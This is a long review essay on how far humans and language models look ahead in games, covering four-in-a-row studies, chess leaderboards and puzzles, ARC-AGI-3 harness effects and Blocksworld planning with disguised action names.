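Practice may deepen search by helping players recognize patterns faster. In a memory experiment, 19 people who had completed the learning experiment and 19 newcomers each saw positions for ten seconds and then rebuilt them. The practised players were better at restoring the patterns that matter in the game. In one position, they restored a line of three 84% of the time, compared with 42% for newcomers. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that a player who sees these patterns clearly can evaluate more positions per second and so search further. This resembles the argument from chess that chunks and templates make search possible. The experiment fits their explanation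 but doesn't test it directly, since nobody trained players to recognize patterns and then measured whether their search deepened.

The apparent gain in depth might instead reflect patterns that people learn with practice but that the model's evaluation lacks, such as an arrangement that leads to a double threat. People would then avoid trouble by recognizing these patterns, but the model could reproduce their moves only by searching further. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that the fitting procedure did not confuse depth with the weights of patterns already in the model, and that stronger players still had greater depth under every alternative model for which they could calculate it. These results make the explanation less likely, though the researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out patterns that nobody has thought to include.

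### How far to trust the depth estimates

Van Opheusden and colleagues also tested their depth measure by having thirty people play games with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. If the measure reflects calculation, it should rise when people have more time to think. It rose by about 0.6 plies between the 5-second and 20-second limits.

However, the players' results did not improve. According to the model, they overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which cancelled out the benefit of searching further. The reason is unclear, but a longer search may give people more to keep track of. The fit might also have overestimated both depth and oversights in the same games, since these errors would have opposite effects on playing strength. The experiment supports the claim that depth increases with thinking time, but shows that a higher estimated depth does not guarantee better play.

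The absolute depth estimates call for more caution. The best-fitting models plan 4 to 6 plies ahead, which is further than players say they look and than some earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues give two reasons not to take this figure literally. Noise accumulates along each line, so the model plans the first few moves concretely and the later ones only loosely. The model also stops searching at a random point, often long after its choice has settled, whereas people are better at judging when to stop. When the researchers added a rule that ends the search once the decision is unlikely to change, the estimated depth fell.

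The size of the drop depends on how strict the rule is, and the right setting cannot be determined from the moves alone. But the increase with expertise appeared across a range of settings, so the model supports the claim that practised players search deeper than beginners more strongly than it supports any estimate of how many plies either group searches.

Researchers can also observe part of the search. In *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems*, Amir, Tyomkin and Hart (2022) gave people endgame positions from similar line-making games and a spare board for trying moves before choosing one. People tried few moves, yet their accuracy fell much more slowly than the complexity of the positions grew. They concentrated on winning sequences that their own last move made possible, so they tended to miss the opponent's winning moves. These records show the lines people explored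 on the board, but not anything they worked out in their heads.

How far ahead people plan also depends on how much planning a problem requires. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, built puzzles with a known minimum planning depth, which the chess experiments lacked. Players had to trace a path through every gem on a grid without visiting any point twice. Always heading for the nearest gem solved some puzzles, but others required planning for up to eight gems at once to avoid a dead end. Eluchans and colleagues compared the first attempts of 65 people, before any backtracking, with programs that planned for one to eight gems at once. At each level of difficulty, the program that planned to the minimum depth required matched people most often.

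People's choices also became more erratic as the required depth increased, so deep plans were harder for them to form or carry out. These puzzles have no opponent, so a plan of eight gems is not comparable to a line of eight plies. Still, the results support the suspicion, raised by the chess experiments, that people can plan deeper than they usually do.

### Playing a game for the first time

Even the first session of the learning experiment gave people time to get used to four-in-a-row. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied people without such practice. The researchers made 121 games in which players place pieces on a grid. Nearly all the games were new to the participants. They varied in board size, the number of pieces needed in a row and other rules. For example, diagonal lines might not count, one player might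 place two pieces on the first turn, or the first player to complete a line might lose.

Collins and colleagues explain people's choices with a model called the Intuitive Gamer. It looks at each legal move and asks how far it extends the player's own line, how far it blocks the opponent's and how close it is to the centre. The value of a move is

V = 2^n₁ + 2^n₂ + 2^(1−d)

where n₁ is the length of the player's new line, n₂ reflects the length of the line the opponent could have made on that square, and d is the distance from the centre, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The model adds 1 to n₁ for a winning move and subtracts 0.5 from n₂ unless the move prevents an immediate loss. In a game of four in a row, completing a line therefore contributes 32 points, blocking the opponent's fourth piece contributes 16 and making a line of three contributes 8. The model usually picks a move with a high value,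 with some randomness.

This is a version of the myopic player described earlier, because it does not compute the opponent's reply. It still blocks immediate threats, because its evaluation gives a higher score to moves that block them. A sensible defensive move is therefore poor evidence of lookahead, even from someone who has only just read the rules.

Collins and colleagues compared this model with an Expert Gamer based on work by van Opheusden and colleagues. The Expert Gamer evaluates the whole board and searches to a depth of about five.

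| Measure | Intuitive Gamer | Expert Gamer |
|---|---|---|
| Positions evaluated per move | 57 | 31,418 |
| Variation explained in people's forecasts of who would benefit from the rules | 81% | 65% |
| Correct forecasts of the result under perfect play | 75% | 92% |

The forecasts in the second row came from 238 people who read the rules and saw an empty board, but did not play. They estimated how likely the first player was to win and how likely a draw was. To make the same forecast, the Intuitive Gamer simulates about six games against itself and counts the results. It plays these games to the end but chooses every move by the shallow method above, so Collins and colleagues call the simulation "flat". It matched people's answers almost as well as random variation between people allows. The Expert Gamer's forecasts were more accurate, but they matched people's answers less well because people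 were correct only 69% of the time.

In a second experiment, 302 people played against each other. The experiment covered 41 games, including tic-tac-toe and the 4-by-9 version of four-in-a-row, and no one played the same game twice. Across 9,892 moves, the Intuitive Gamer typically gave the move a person chose about 1.7 times the probability that the Expert Gamer gave it. The Expert Gamer predicted people's moves only slightly better than a model that moves at random. It often gave high probability to a few strong moves that seem odd to a beginner, and it spread probability over many moves when it evaluated a position as lost.

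Collins and colleagues also fitted a mixture of the three models to each game. The Intuitive Gamer was the largest component in 37 of the 41 games. The exceptions included tic-tac-toe, which people already knew, and some games with unusual rules, such as those where a player who completes a line loses.

These results are strong evidence that newcomers do not play like an accurate searcher looking five plies ahead, but weaker evidence that they consider only their own next move. The two models differ in how they evaluate positions as well as in how deeply they search, so the better fit can't be attributed to depth alone. The supplement to the 2025 preprint of the study by Collins, Zhang and colleagues provides a fairer comparison. It describes a version of the Intuitive Gamer that also considers the opponent's likely reply and the player's best next move. This version fitted people's choices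 only slightly worse than the one-move version, and the difference largely disappeared towards the end of games. People may find it easier to look ahead when fewer legal moves remain, or they may try harder when the game is about to be decided.

Players also had little reason to calculate for long, since they earned only 50 cents for a win and played each game once. Although the rules were new, the goal of lining up pieces on a grid was familiar. In a game with unfamiliar goals, people might not know which simple features to evaluate.

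### From newcomer to practised player

The two sets of experiments suggest that people search little when they start a new game and look further ahead as they practise. But neither set used one model to follow the same players through this change, and their depth estimates for beginners differ. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated a depth of about five in the first session, whereas Collins and colleagues found that a depth of one best describes newcomers.

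Part of the difference may be real, since people can learn in half an hour of play, but much of it probably comes from differences between the models. The model of van Opheusden and colleagues allows for pruning and overlooked patterns, so it can search many moves ahead and still make many of the mistakes people make. The Expert Gamer has no equivalent of overlooked patterns, and a five-ply search plays much better without such lapses. The difference therefore doesn't show that people gain four plies of depth in their first session.

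The improvement with practice may also be specific to the game. If people search deeper because they recognize lines of two and three more quickly, that skill should help in other line-making games but not much in games with different patterns. Neither group of researchers tested this by moving practised players to another game.

People who search shallowly in a new game may still be able to plan. The people in the gem experiment never saw the same map twice, yet their first attempts on the hardest puzzles were most like those of a program planning for eight gems. They could see the whole route and earned more points for solving a puzzle quickly, so they had both the information and the incentive to plan ahead. Someone playing an unfamiliar game against an opponent may search less because they can't easily tell which sequences of moves to consider, or because a reasonable move is good enough.

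## Scores of language models in chess and other games

Some language models could play chess before developers began training models to reason at length. In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a version of GPT-3.5 that continues a piece of text instead of answering in a conversation. Programmers found that it played respectable chess, while chat models, including much newer ones, played badly. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a leaderboard based on games between language models and chess programs of known strength, gives the text-completion model a rating of 1643, the chat version of GPT-3.5 −500, and GPT-4o, a chat model from November 2024, −53. The completion model probably does better because it can continue a game record in the same format as the many games in its training data. It writes no analysis before it moves, so its rating indicates how well a language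 model can play chess without written reasoning.

### Games against a random mover

Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, tested more than 50 models, starting with a very weak opponent. Each model played black in 30 games against a program that picks legal moves at random. On every turn, the model could ask to see the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. It saw no record of earlier moves, so it had to plan afresh each time. A model lost if it gave three invalid responses in a row or went through ten exchanges without moving, and a game that reached 100 moves was a draw. The results for the 44 models that scored above zero were:

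| Average result | 15 reasoning models | 29 other models |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Draws | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Losses by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Losses for not following instructions | 24.4% | 71.9% |

A random mover almost never delivers checkmate, so the models lost mainly by failing to follow the instructions. These failures explain much, but not all, of the gap between reasoning models and non-reasoning models. When models did follow the instructions, reasoning models won about 60% of their games and non-reasoning models about 2.5%. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, drew 27 of its 30 games, mostly by moving pieces around until the move limit. To win, a model had to checkmate its opponent, which takes several purposeful moves in a row but little lookahead when the opponent doesn't defend.

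More reasoning also improved a single model's moves. Kolasani and colleagues counted a move as a blunder if it reduced the player's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. OpenAI's o4-mini blundered on 11.2% of its moves at its low reasoning setting and on 4.2% at medium. GPT-4.1-mini, which is not a reasoning model, blundered on 31.3%. The comparison between o4-mini's two settings is more informative than the one with GPT-4.1-mini, because o4-mini's chess knowledge is presumably the same at both settings. The improvement may have come from checking where the pieces stood rather than from looking further ahead.

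To compare the best models with people, Kolasani and colleagues had them play Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable strength. Its weakest setting corresponds to a rating of about 250 on the site Chess.com, and each further level adds 125. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, a player rated R should on average score

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rᵢ − R)/400))

against an opponent rated Rᵢ. The model's rating is the value of R at which its expected scores add up to the points it actually won. OpenAI's o3, at its low setting, came out at 758, slightly above the average Chess.com player. A player of that strength would score only about 3% against the strongest version of the engine that o3 faced, which was rated 1375.

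Newer models soon scored much higher. By May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led the LLM Chess leaderboard with a score of 1532, just ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 1511 (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*).

In August 2025 Kaggle, a competition site owned by Google, held a knockout chess tournament for language models in its Game Arena, and o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none in the final. Such results rank the models against each other but don't measure how well they play by human standards.

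Kolasani and colleagues found a moderate positive correlation between models' scores on LLM Chess and on LiveCodeBench, a difficult test of competitive programming. They took this as a sign that LLM Chess draws on reasoning ability. However, larger models with better training data tend to score higher on almost any test, so the correlation could appear even if chess and programming depended on separate skills.

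### Ratings in late 2026

The Lichess-calibrated leaderboard covers much newer models than the original LLM Chess experiments. By November 2026 its ratings included these:

| Player and reasoning setting | Released | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | February 2026 | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 |
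| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | November 2026 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | July 2026 | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 |

The top rating for a language model converts to about 2130 on the International Chess Federation's scale, a little below the usual level of a master. The best models therefore play like strong club players, though many of these ratings are based on few games.

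The ratings follow progress in reasoning only loosely. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits it with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem. Yet its chess rating is no higher than that of a text-completion model released almost three years earlier. The older model plays decent chess without written reasoning, probably because better recall of game records makes up for the lack of it.

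Google's models showed no clear improvement at chess between February and November 2026. The difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon is well within the margin of error, though Gemini 4 Carbon cost less than a tenth as much per game. Over the same period, the scores of Google's models on ARC-AGI-3, a test based on unfamiliar games, rose from near zero to 99%.

OpenAI's models show a closer connection between gains in mathematics and chess. Between April and September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which have chess ratings of 464, 1507 and 1864 at the medium setting. Its models also became much better at mathematics during those months. The higher chess ratings could mean that reasoning gains transferred to chess, or that OpenAI added chess to its training.

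### Epoch AI's Chess Puzzles

*Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests one decision at a time, whereas a full game mixes many kinds of positions and ends in a single result. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, created its 100 positions, each of which has only one best move. A model receives each position as a line of text and has to name that move. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so guessing would succeed roughly 3% of the time.

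Epoch AI made the positions in a way that rules out some shortcuts. A program played the first six moves of each game at random, which moves the game away from memorized openings. The chess engine Stockfish then played on at a randomly chosen strength. Stockfish at full strength then searched these games for positions with a single best move that the weaker version had missed. Epoch AI removed positions in which the best move captured an undefended piece or used a less valuable piece to take a more valuable one, so a player who only counts material after the next move would do badly.

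This makes lookahead useful but not necessary. The positions have no known minimum search depth, and a player with good enough judgement could recognize many of the right moves without calculating. The network of Ruoss and colleagues, for example, plays well without explicit search. The scoring also gives no credit for a move almost as good as the best one. Centipawn loss, which researchers have used to study unfamiliar positions, distinguishes near misses from blunders.

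When Epoch AI published the test in December 2025, the best model solved less than 40% of the puzzles. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 64%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 came out later, so 64% is best treated as a lower bound for current models.

Epoch AI also gave five people 20 puzzles each:

| Player's rating | Puzzles solved | Average minutes per puzzle |
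|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 75% | 2.0 |
| 2035 | 75% | not reported |
| 2265 | 50% | 3.2 |
| 1700 | 47% | 6.5 |
| 2000 (Chess.com) | 40% | 6.8 |

Epoch AI excluded one of the fourth player's puzzles because that player had accidentally seen the solution. The five players solved 57 of the remaining 99 puzzles, or 58%. These puzzles were somewhat harder than the full set, and models scored an average of 5.4 percentage points lower on them. If GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by the same amount, it would be about 59%, close to the players' 58%.

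Twenty puzzles are too few to rank individual players. Someone who can solve 60% of such puzzles would score between 40% and 80% about 19 times in 20, a range that includes all five results. The players also spent only a few minutes on each puzzle, and strong players might do better with more time.

GPT-5.6 Sol appears to be stronger in single positions than in whole games, a pattern that Ciancarini and Pareschi warned about. It roughly matched players rated between 1700 and 2400 on the puzzles, but its rating in games is below 1600. The size of the gap is uncertain because the rating scales differ.

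### Games without instructions

Chess results don't show how much a model already knew about chess. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, avoids this problem by using games invented for the test. The games are turn-based, two-dimensional puzzles, and the player isn't told the rules or the goal. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize lists four abilities that the games require.

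Exploration means acting to find out what happens, such as pressing a control to see which object moves. Modelling means turning these observations into rules that predict what the next action will do. Goal-setting means working out what counts as success. Planning and execution means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the goal, and correcting it when something unexpected happens.

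Lookahead, as in chess, belongs to the last of these abilities. A player needs a model of the rules before it can search ahead, so the first three abilities supply what a chess player gets from the rulebook. The search itself is simpler in that a player who knows the rules can work out a complete route in advance, because the games are deterministic and have closed-ended goals.

The score compares the number of actions a player uses with a human baseline. To set this baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. People have solved every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

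At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to R&D World. By November, the test was nearly saturated. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

Part of this rise came from a change in the harness, the software around a model that supplies its prompts, memory and tools. In July 2026, ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, discarded a model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI found that this made GPT-5.6 Sol work out the game again before every action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of dropping them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

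ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses, which it describes in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both at every reasoning setting:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
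|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% came from the adapter, while the 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with which it is widely compared, came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains this difference, which TNW's own earlier coverage had missed. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also came with an adapter, as Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026*. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the same model on the standard harness.

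The table suggests that memory was the main obstacle for GPT-6 Astra. With the adapter, it scored almost as well with no extra reasoning as with the maximum, while without the adapter more reasoning generally helped. A model that loses its earlier conclusions has to use reasoning to recover them. The adapter scores are also too close to 100% to show differences in planning. If planning ten actions ahead is enough for every level, a model that can plan thirty ahead would score no higher than one that can plan only ten.

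There is still some direct evidence of planning. GPT-6 Astra wrote compact notes that listed several actions in order, such as three successive changes to the lengths of two mechanisms. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. However, the score doesn't separate actions saved by finding a short route from those saved by needing fewer experiments to discover the rules. To measure lookahead separately, ARC Prize could tell players the rules and the goal beforehand, then count their actions.

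ARC Prize's analysis suggests that understanding a game is harder for models than completing it. Once the leading models understood how a game worked, they generally completed it about as efficiently as people did. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even in games they could solve. The rise in scores is therefore strong evidence that models became better at learning the rules of an unfamiliar game, but weaker evidence that they search further ahead once they know the rules.

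ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat, and then one to predict where the patrols would go. In other games it wrote its own search algorithms. This is lookahead, but ordinary software carries out the search. That distinction matters a great deal for whether training in mathematics improves a model's own lookahead, because writing a search program is itself a programming task, though it may matter little to someone who wants to know what an AI agent can accomplish.

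### Card games and practice

Epoch AI has also tested models on longer games that involve chance. In Slay the Spire, a player fights a series of battles with a deck of cards and improves the deck between them. A good early choice may not help until many battles later, and the player can't know which cards will come up. Simon Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that leading models, which could barely win the game a few months earlier, now win more than 90% of the time at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

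Players have written a great deal about Slay the Spire, so models' results in it, like those in chess, may partly reflect prior knowledge. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomized challenge in the sequel. The sequel came out after the model's training data ended, but this is only partial evidence that the model can win without prior knowledge, because it is a single success and the sequel closely resembles the first game.

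The board game Earthborne Rangers gives some indication of whether models improve with practice, as people did at four-in-a-row. Epoch AI at first found that models' scores stayed roughly flat over repeated games, well below an expert human's. Since GPT-6 Astra, the leading models' average has been above the median human's. According to Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, two versions of Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Their scores alone don't show whether they learned to plan further ahead or just which cards and places are useful.

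### How illegal moves, token limits and harnesses change a score

On the Lichess-calibrated leaderboard, a model that plays an illegal move gets another try, but a second illegal move in the same game forfeits it. Small differences in how often models play legal moves therefore lead to large differences in how often they forfeit. If games last 40 moves and illegal attempts are spread evenly, Gemini 4 Carbon, whose first attempts are legal 99.8% of the time, would forfeit about 0.3% of its games. Claude Fable 5.2, at 98.2%, would forfeit about 16%, and a model at 95% would forfeit about 60%.

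Forfeiting 16% of games against equal opponents would lower a player's rating by about 55 points, so illegal moves explain little of the gap of nearly 400 points between Fable and Gemini. Illegal moves matter much more at the bottom of the leaderboard. The random mover has a fixed rating of 400, and about half of the 141 entries rank below it, including GPT-4, rated 6. These models lose because they make illegal moves, which the random mover never does, and not because they choose worse than chance among legal moves.

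Changes to the harness can affect scores as much as more reasoning. Kolasani and colleagues repeated their games against the random mover under different conditions, counting a draw as half a win. At its low setting, o4-mini scored 73% in the normal version and 97% when the prompt supplied the board and the legal moves, so that the model had only to choose a move. Changing only the board notation raised its score to 95%. Removing the list of legal moves lowered the score of xAI's Grok 3 Mini from 62% to 37%, but raised o4-mini's to 87%. With 30 games per condition, chance could explain a difference of about ten points, but not the largest of these changes. By comparison, raising a model's reasoning setting from low to high improved its score by at most 20%.

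The same model can therefore have very different ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rating of 1511 on LLM Chess and, according to an earlier issue of Doroshenko's digest, 1874 on a third leaderboard. This could reflect different scales, which the notes to the *LLM Chess* leaderboard warn about. But different scales can't explain why GPT-5.5 was 21 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on LLM Chess and is about 1,570 points behind it on the Lichess-calibrated leaderboard at the same medium setting.

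Unlike the other leaderboard, LLM Chess lets a model request the legal moves. On the other leaderboard, 97.6% of GPT-5.5's first attempts are legal, so by the calculation above it would forfeit about a quarter of its 40-move games. That would lower its rating, but not nearly enough to explain the gap. Until someone finds the cause, neither number is a reliable measure of how well GPT-5.5 plays chess.

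Limits on time and tokens can also make a model look weaker than it is. An outside audit of Chess Puzzles in October 2026 found that several versions of Claude often used up their token allowance without submitting a move, which counted as a wrong answer. In version 2 of the test, released that month, Epoch AI prompts a model to continue if its response is cut short, and asks for an immediate move if the full allowance runs out. Overall scores were broadly similar, but Epoch AI no longer displays the old ones because they are not exactly comparable. Kolasani and colleagues found a related problem with OpenAI's models, which timed out more often at higher reasoning settings. The researchers included games with these errors when they rated models against the chess engine, so longer thinking could lower a model's rating by causing timeouts.

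The choice of harness may change which model ranks first on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness, according to Mowshowitz, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. In ARC Prize's results table, where Astra's score comes from the adapter, Astra leads with 100% to Fable's 97.72%.

OpenAI argues that tests should use the same settings as its customers because its models were trained to work with those settings. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that a standard setup without special settings for each company keeps comparisons fair. OpenAI's approach makes sense for estimating what a model can achieve in practice. But comparing lookahead in two models requires a harness that lets both retain their earlier reasoning, because a model that loses its plan after every action will look like one that never made a plan.

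## Tests that vary how familiar or how long a problem is

Ratings and puzzle scores combine many sources of difficulty. Some researchers try to separate them by changing one feature of a problem and keeping the others as constant as they can. Most have varied either how familiar the problem looks or how many steps its solution takes. Changing only a problem's appearance leaves its search tree the same, so a model that relies on lookahead should do almost as well as before. The results of varying length are harder to interpret, because a solution can take thousands of steps without requiring any lookahead.

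### Common, near-familiar and random chess positions

Pleiss and colleagues gave 1,500 chess positions to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5. A third of the positions were common, each occurring at least 1,000 times in a database of 2.7 million games between masters. Another third were near-familiar positions, which resemble openings because the researchers made them by playing ten random moves from the start of a game. They kept only positions that were not in the database. For the last third, they scattered ten pieces per side over the board, much as Chase and Simon had done to weaken a master's memory. The models received each position as a line of text and had to name the best move without using tools.

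All three models did worst on the random boards, and progress was slowest there too. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, both without extended reasoning, average centipawn loss fell by 70% in common positions, 11% in near-familiar ones and 6% in random ones. Even with illegal moves excluded, GPT-5 played no better on the random boards than a program that picks legal moves at random.

GPT-5 played much better at a moderate reasoning setting. The published percentages make the size of this improvement hard to see, because they divide each gain by the later, smaller loss and so run as high as 580%. Working backwards from them, and dividing by the earlier loss instead, gives these results:

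| Positions | Loss without reasoning | Loss with reasoning | Reduction | Tokens per move | Centipawns saved per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 51 | 12 | 77% | 3,426 | 12 |
| Near-familiar | 466 | 69 | 85% | 11,800 | 34 |
| Random | 873 | 299 | 66% | 16,953 | 34 |

Reasoning helped in every condition. It reduced the loss by the largest proportion in near-familiar positions, which no master in the database had reached. On the random boards, GPT-5 used five times as many tokens as in common positions, but its loss was 25 times as large.

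Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies stored knowledge, partly because their measure of improvement per token falls by 89% from common to random positions. But if improvement is measured in centipawns, the reduction in loss per token nearly triples. Neither measure is clearly right, since a player who loses only 51 centipawns per move has little room to improve. Neither shows how much an additional token helps, which would require testing several reasoning settings rather than two.

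Illegal moves also have a large effect on the averages. GPT-5 without reasoning chose an illegal move in about 34% of all positions. Each illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000 centipawns, so these moves account for roughly 340 of its average loss of 464. The experiment therefore largely measures whether a model can follow the rules on an unfamiliar board. Reasoning made illegal moves rarer in all three conditions, which may again reflect better tracking of the pieces rather than deeper search.

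GPT-5's losses on random boards must be very uneven, because they average 299 per move with a standard deviation of 428. The average therefore doesn't establish the claim by Pleiss and colleagues that GPT-5 still creates a losing disadvantage with every move. If 27% of the moves lost 1,000 and the rest lost about 40, the average and standard deviation would be about the same. A model with that record would choose a decent move most of the time, and make an illegal move or a disastrous blunder about one time in four.

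Random placement also changes more than familiarity. It will often leave one player far ahead or several pieces under attack, so a careless move loses much more than it would in a quiet opening. A player who is winning easily may lose 300 centipawns without putting the win at risk. Pleiss and colleagues adjusted for such differences by dividing each model's loss by a random mover's, but they report this adjustment only for the models without extended reasoning. They didn't give the positions to people, so nobody knows how much worse a human master would play on the same boards.

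The experiment tested only OpenAI's models, and the researchers collected their data between August and October 2025. Chess scores for the company's models have risen sharply since then, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar positions may have changed. The results support the claim that GPT-5 played far better in familiar positions, but not the stronger claim that reasoning adds nothing when a model can't rely on memory.

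### A network with known training data

Outsiders can't check which positions were in GPT-5's training data. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, avoided this problem by training their own 270-million-parameter network. Like the one Ruoss and colleagues built, it picks a move directly from the position, without writing anything or running an explicit search. It learned to copy Stockfish's moves on roughly 525 million positions from Lichess games. Pawn promotion can give a player more pieces of some type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. The researchers removed every such position from the training data.

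| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unseen sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Two to four rooks and 3 to 15 knights against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The puzzles provide the fairest comparison because each has only one good move, and the network's score on them fell by less than three percentage points with the unfamiliar pieces. In other positions, a move that differs from Stockfish's may be just as good. With 15 knights against a lone king, White may have dozens of winning moves, so 2% agreement with Stockfish is weak evidence about the quality of the network's choices.

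Mészáros and colleagues avoided this difficulty by testing the network on whole games, in tournaments against weakened versions of Stockfish. In standard chess, the network finished 115 Elo points above the version at skill level 2. In Chess960, a variant that starts with the back-row pieces shuffled, it finished 124 points below the same version. But its Lichess rating was almost the same in both games (1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960). The researchers suggest that human opponents also rely on memorized openings, so the shuffle hurts them as much as it hurts the network, whereas Stockfish searches as usual.

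The network did much worse at Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything White has. It usually moved legally but came last in the tournament. The 2026 conference version of the study, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, describes the network's grasp of the rules as robust and its strategy as more limited.

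These results make it harder to use unfamiliar positions as a test of lookahead. A network with no explicit search solved unfamiliar puzzles nearly as well as ordinary ones, so a language model's success in such positions may not come from search either. The network also played legal moves 90% of the time on boards at least as strange as the random ones that GPT-5 struggled with. So GPT-5's illegal moves probably have more to do with how it handles a board written as text than with unfamiliar positions being hard in general.

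### Reading the board, calculating and judging

*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) divides chess into separate skills and tests them with 3,500 questions. Some ask about the rules and the board, such as which moves are legal or where the pieces stand after a sequence of up to 15 moves. Others ask for the first move of a short tactic, solved in fewer than six plies, or for a judgement of who is ahead. The positions come mostly from real games, so the test varies the skill required rather than how familiar the positions are.

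GPT-5's overall score rose from 44.0% without reasoning to 79.3% with it. Wen and colleagues ran six models in both modes, and reasoning raised their scores by an average of 14.7 percentage points. With reasoning, GPT-5 correctly answered 97% of the questions about rules and the board, but only 40% of those about who is ahead, where guessing among the five options would score 20%. The models as a group did worst on short tactics, averaging 17.4%.

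Wen and colleagues attribute the low scores in tactics and judgement to weak search and planning. This is plausible for tactics but less so for judgement, because strong players can often tell at a glance who is ahead. A model might also assess a position well but fail to predict whether Stockfish would score the advantage at 200 or 400 centipawns.

Even in tactics, some failures began before any calculation. GPT-5 sometimes put a knight on the wrong square or invented a piece, and models did significantly better when the prompt also listed where every piece stood. A model that scored 97% on board questions still has this problem, but most of those questions ask about a single board, while a calculation changes the board with every imagined move.

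### Planning problems with disguised names

Planning problems allow a cleaner comparison than random chess boards, which differ from ordinary boards in many ways besides familiarity. The solver receives a starting state, a goal and a list of actions, each with the conditions it requires and the effects it has, and must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In Blocksworld, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues made Blocksworld a standard test for language models with a collection called PlanBench, and they also tried it with the names disguised.

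*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) gives one such disguise. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". A block that rests on another "craves" it. Every plan in the ordinary version has a counterpart of the same length in the disguised one, and both versions have the same dead ends. A program that searches through the formal description does equally well on both, so a model that does worse on the disguised version must have been getting help from the ordinary names.

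Earlier models depended completely on familiar names. In the same 2024 study, a language model trained on planning problems with ordinary names produced no valid plans for the disguised ones. It tended to answer with the original Blocksworld actions instead of the renamed ones.

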